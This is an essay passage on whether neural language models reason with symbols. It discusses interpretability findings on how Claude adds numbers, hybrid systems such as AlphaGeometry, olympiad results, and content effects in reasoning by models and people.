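Networks that learn by backpropagation now do things that critics in the 1980s and 1990s thought would require built-in rules and symbols. Many connectionists will conclude that the critics were wrong, which is fair where critics predicted that learning from examples would never get this far. The critics' objections to eliminative connectionism hold up better, because the variables that Yang and colleagues traced correspond rather well to parts of a symbolic theory.

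Yang and colleagues favor another reading, that the networks succeeded by learning to implement symbols, and suggest that it could resolve the old dispute. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have called this mere implementation, but they had in mind networks wired up by an engineer, whereas these networks acquired their variables through training. Explaining where symbols come from adds something to the classical view, which took them for granted. However, the evidence covers only a few operations, and some of the mechanisms researchers have found look nothing like symbolic rules. For example, to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the sum along one path, works out along another that the last digit must be 5, and combines the two results to get 95.

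Marcus prefers to credit hybrids, systems that join networks to symbolic programs. Trieu Trinh and colleagues described a clear example, AlphaGeometry, in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024). A program deduces everything it can from a figure by fixed rules, and when it gets stuck, a language model proposes an extra point or line. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. The program is stuck until the model suggests the midpoint of the base. A line from there to the opposite corner divides the figure into two triangles with matching sides, and the rules finish the proof. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, against 10 for the best earlier program.

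But hybrids were not always necessary. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaGeometry's successor and a system that wrote its proofs in Lean. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard with language models that worked in ordinary prose, without a proof checker. More than half of OpenAI's October results had no complete Lean proof. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, Lean could confirm Claude's claims about what a chain of theta lifts did, but it could not have produced such a chain.

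How much of a model's reasoning to attribute to symbols also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* suggested in 1986 that people do long multiplication by writing the digits on paper and then taking an easy step with each pair, so the network in the head only has to recognize patterns and change what is on the paper. A reasoning model that writes out its steps and reads them back does much the same. If the written symbols count as part of the system, then both the model and a person working on paper are hybrids of a network and symbols.

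The second reading fits the mechanisms that researchers have traced so far, and the third fits the results that people have most reason to trust. People can believe a 17-million-line proof, for example, because a symbolic checker has verified it. The two readings are compatible, since a network can use variables internally and still benefit from an external program that always keeps track of each step.

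### Whether people reason this way

None of this establishes that people reason as the models do, though there are some striking similarities. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that both models and people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, but it sounds right. A reasoner that applied rules to symbols without regard to their content would not be affected by whether the conclusion was believable. The finding fits connectionist psychology better than classical psychology, though a network trained on human writing may simply have picked up human mistakes.

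Claude's way of adding shows why a model's mechanism should not be inferred from its performance. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as children are taught to do. It had learned that explanation from text, but had learned a different method of adding through practice. People's accounts of their own thinking are often unreliable too, which is one reason psychologists rely on experiments. In the debate over the past tense, most of the conclusions reached came from studies of response times, errors and the effects of brain damage, and models of reasoning would need to pass comparable tests.

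Today's language models show that a network can learn to reason from examples if it is given enough of them, which was long in doubt. But a child learns from about a hundred thousand times less language, and hardly any of it is proofs. This difference in data is the largest obstacle to treating the models as theories of the mind.
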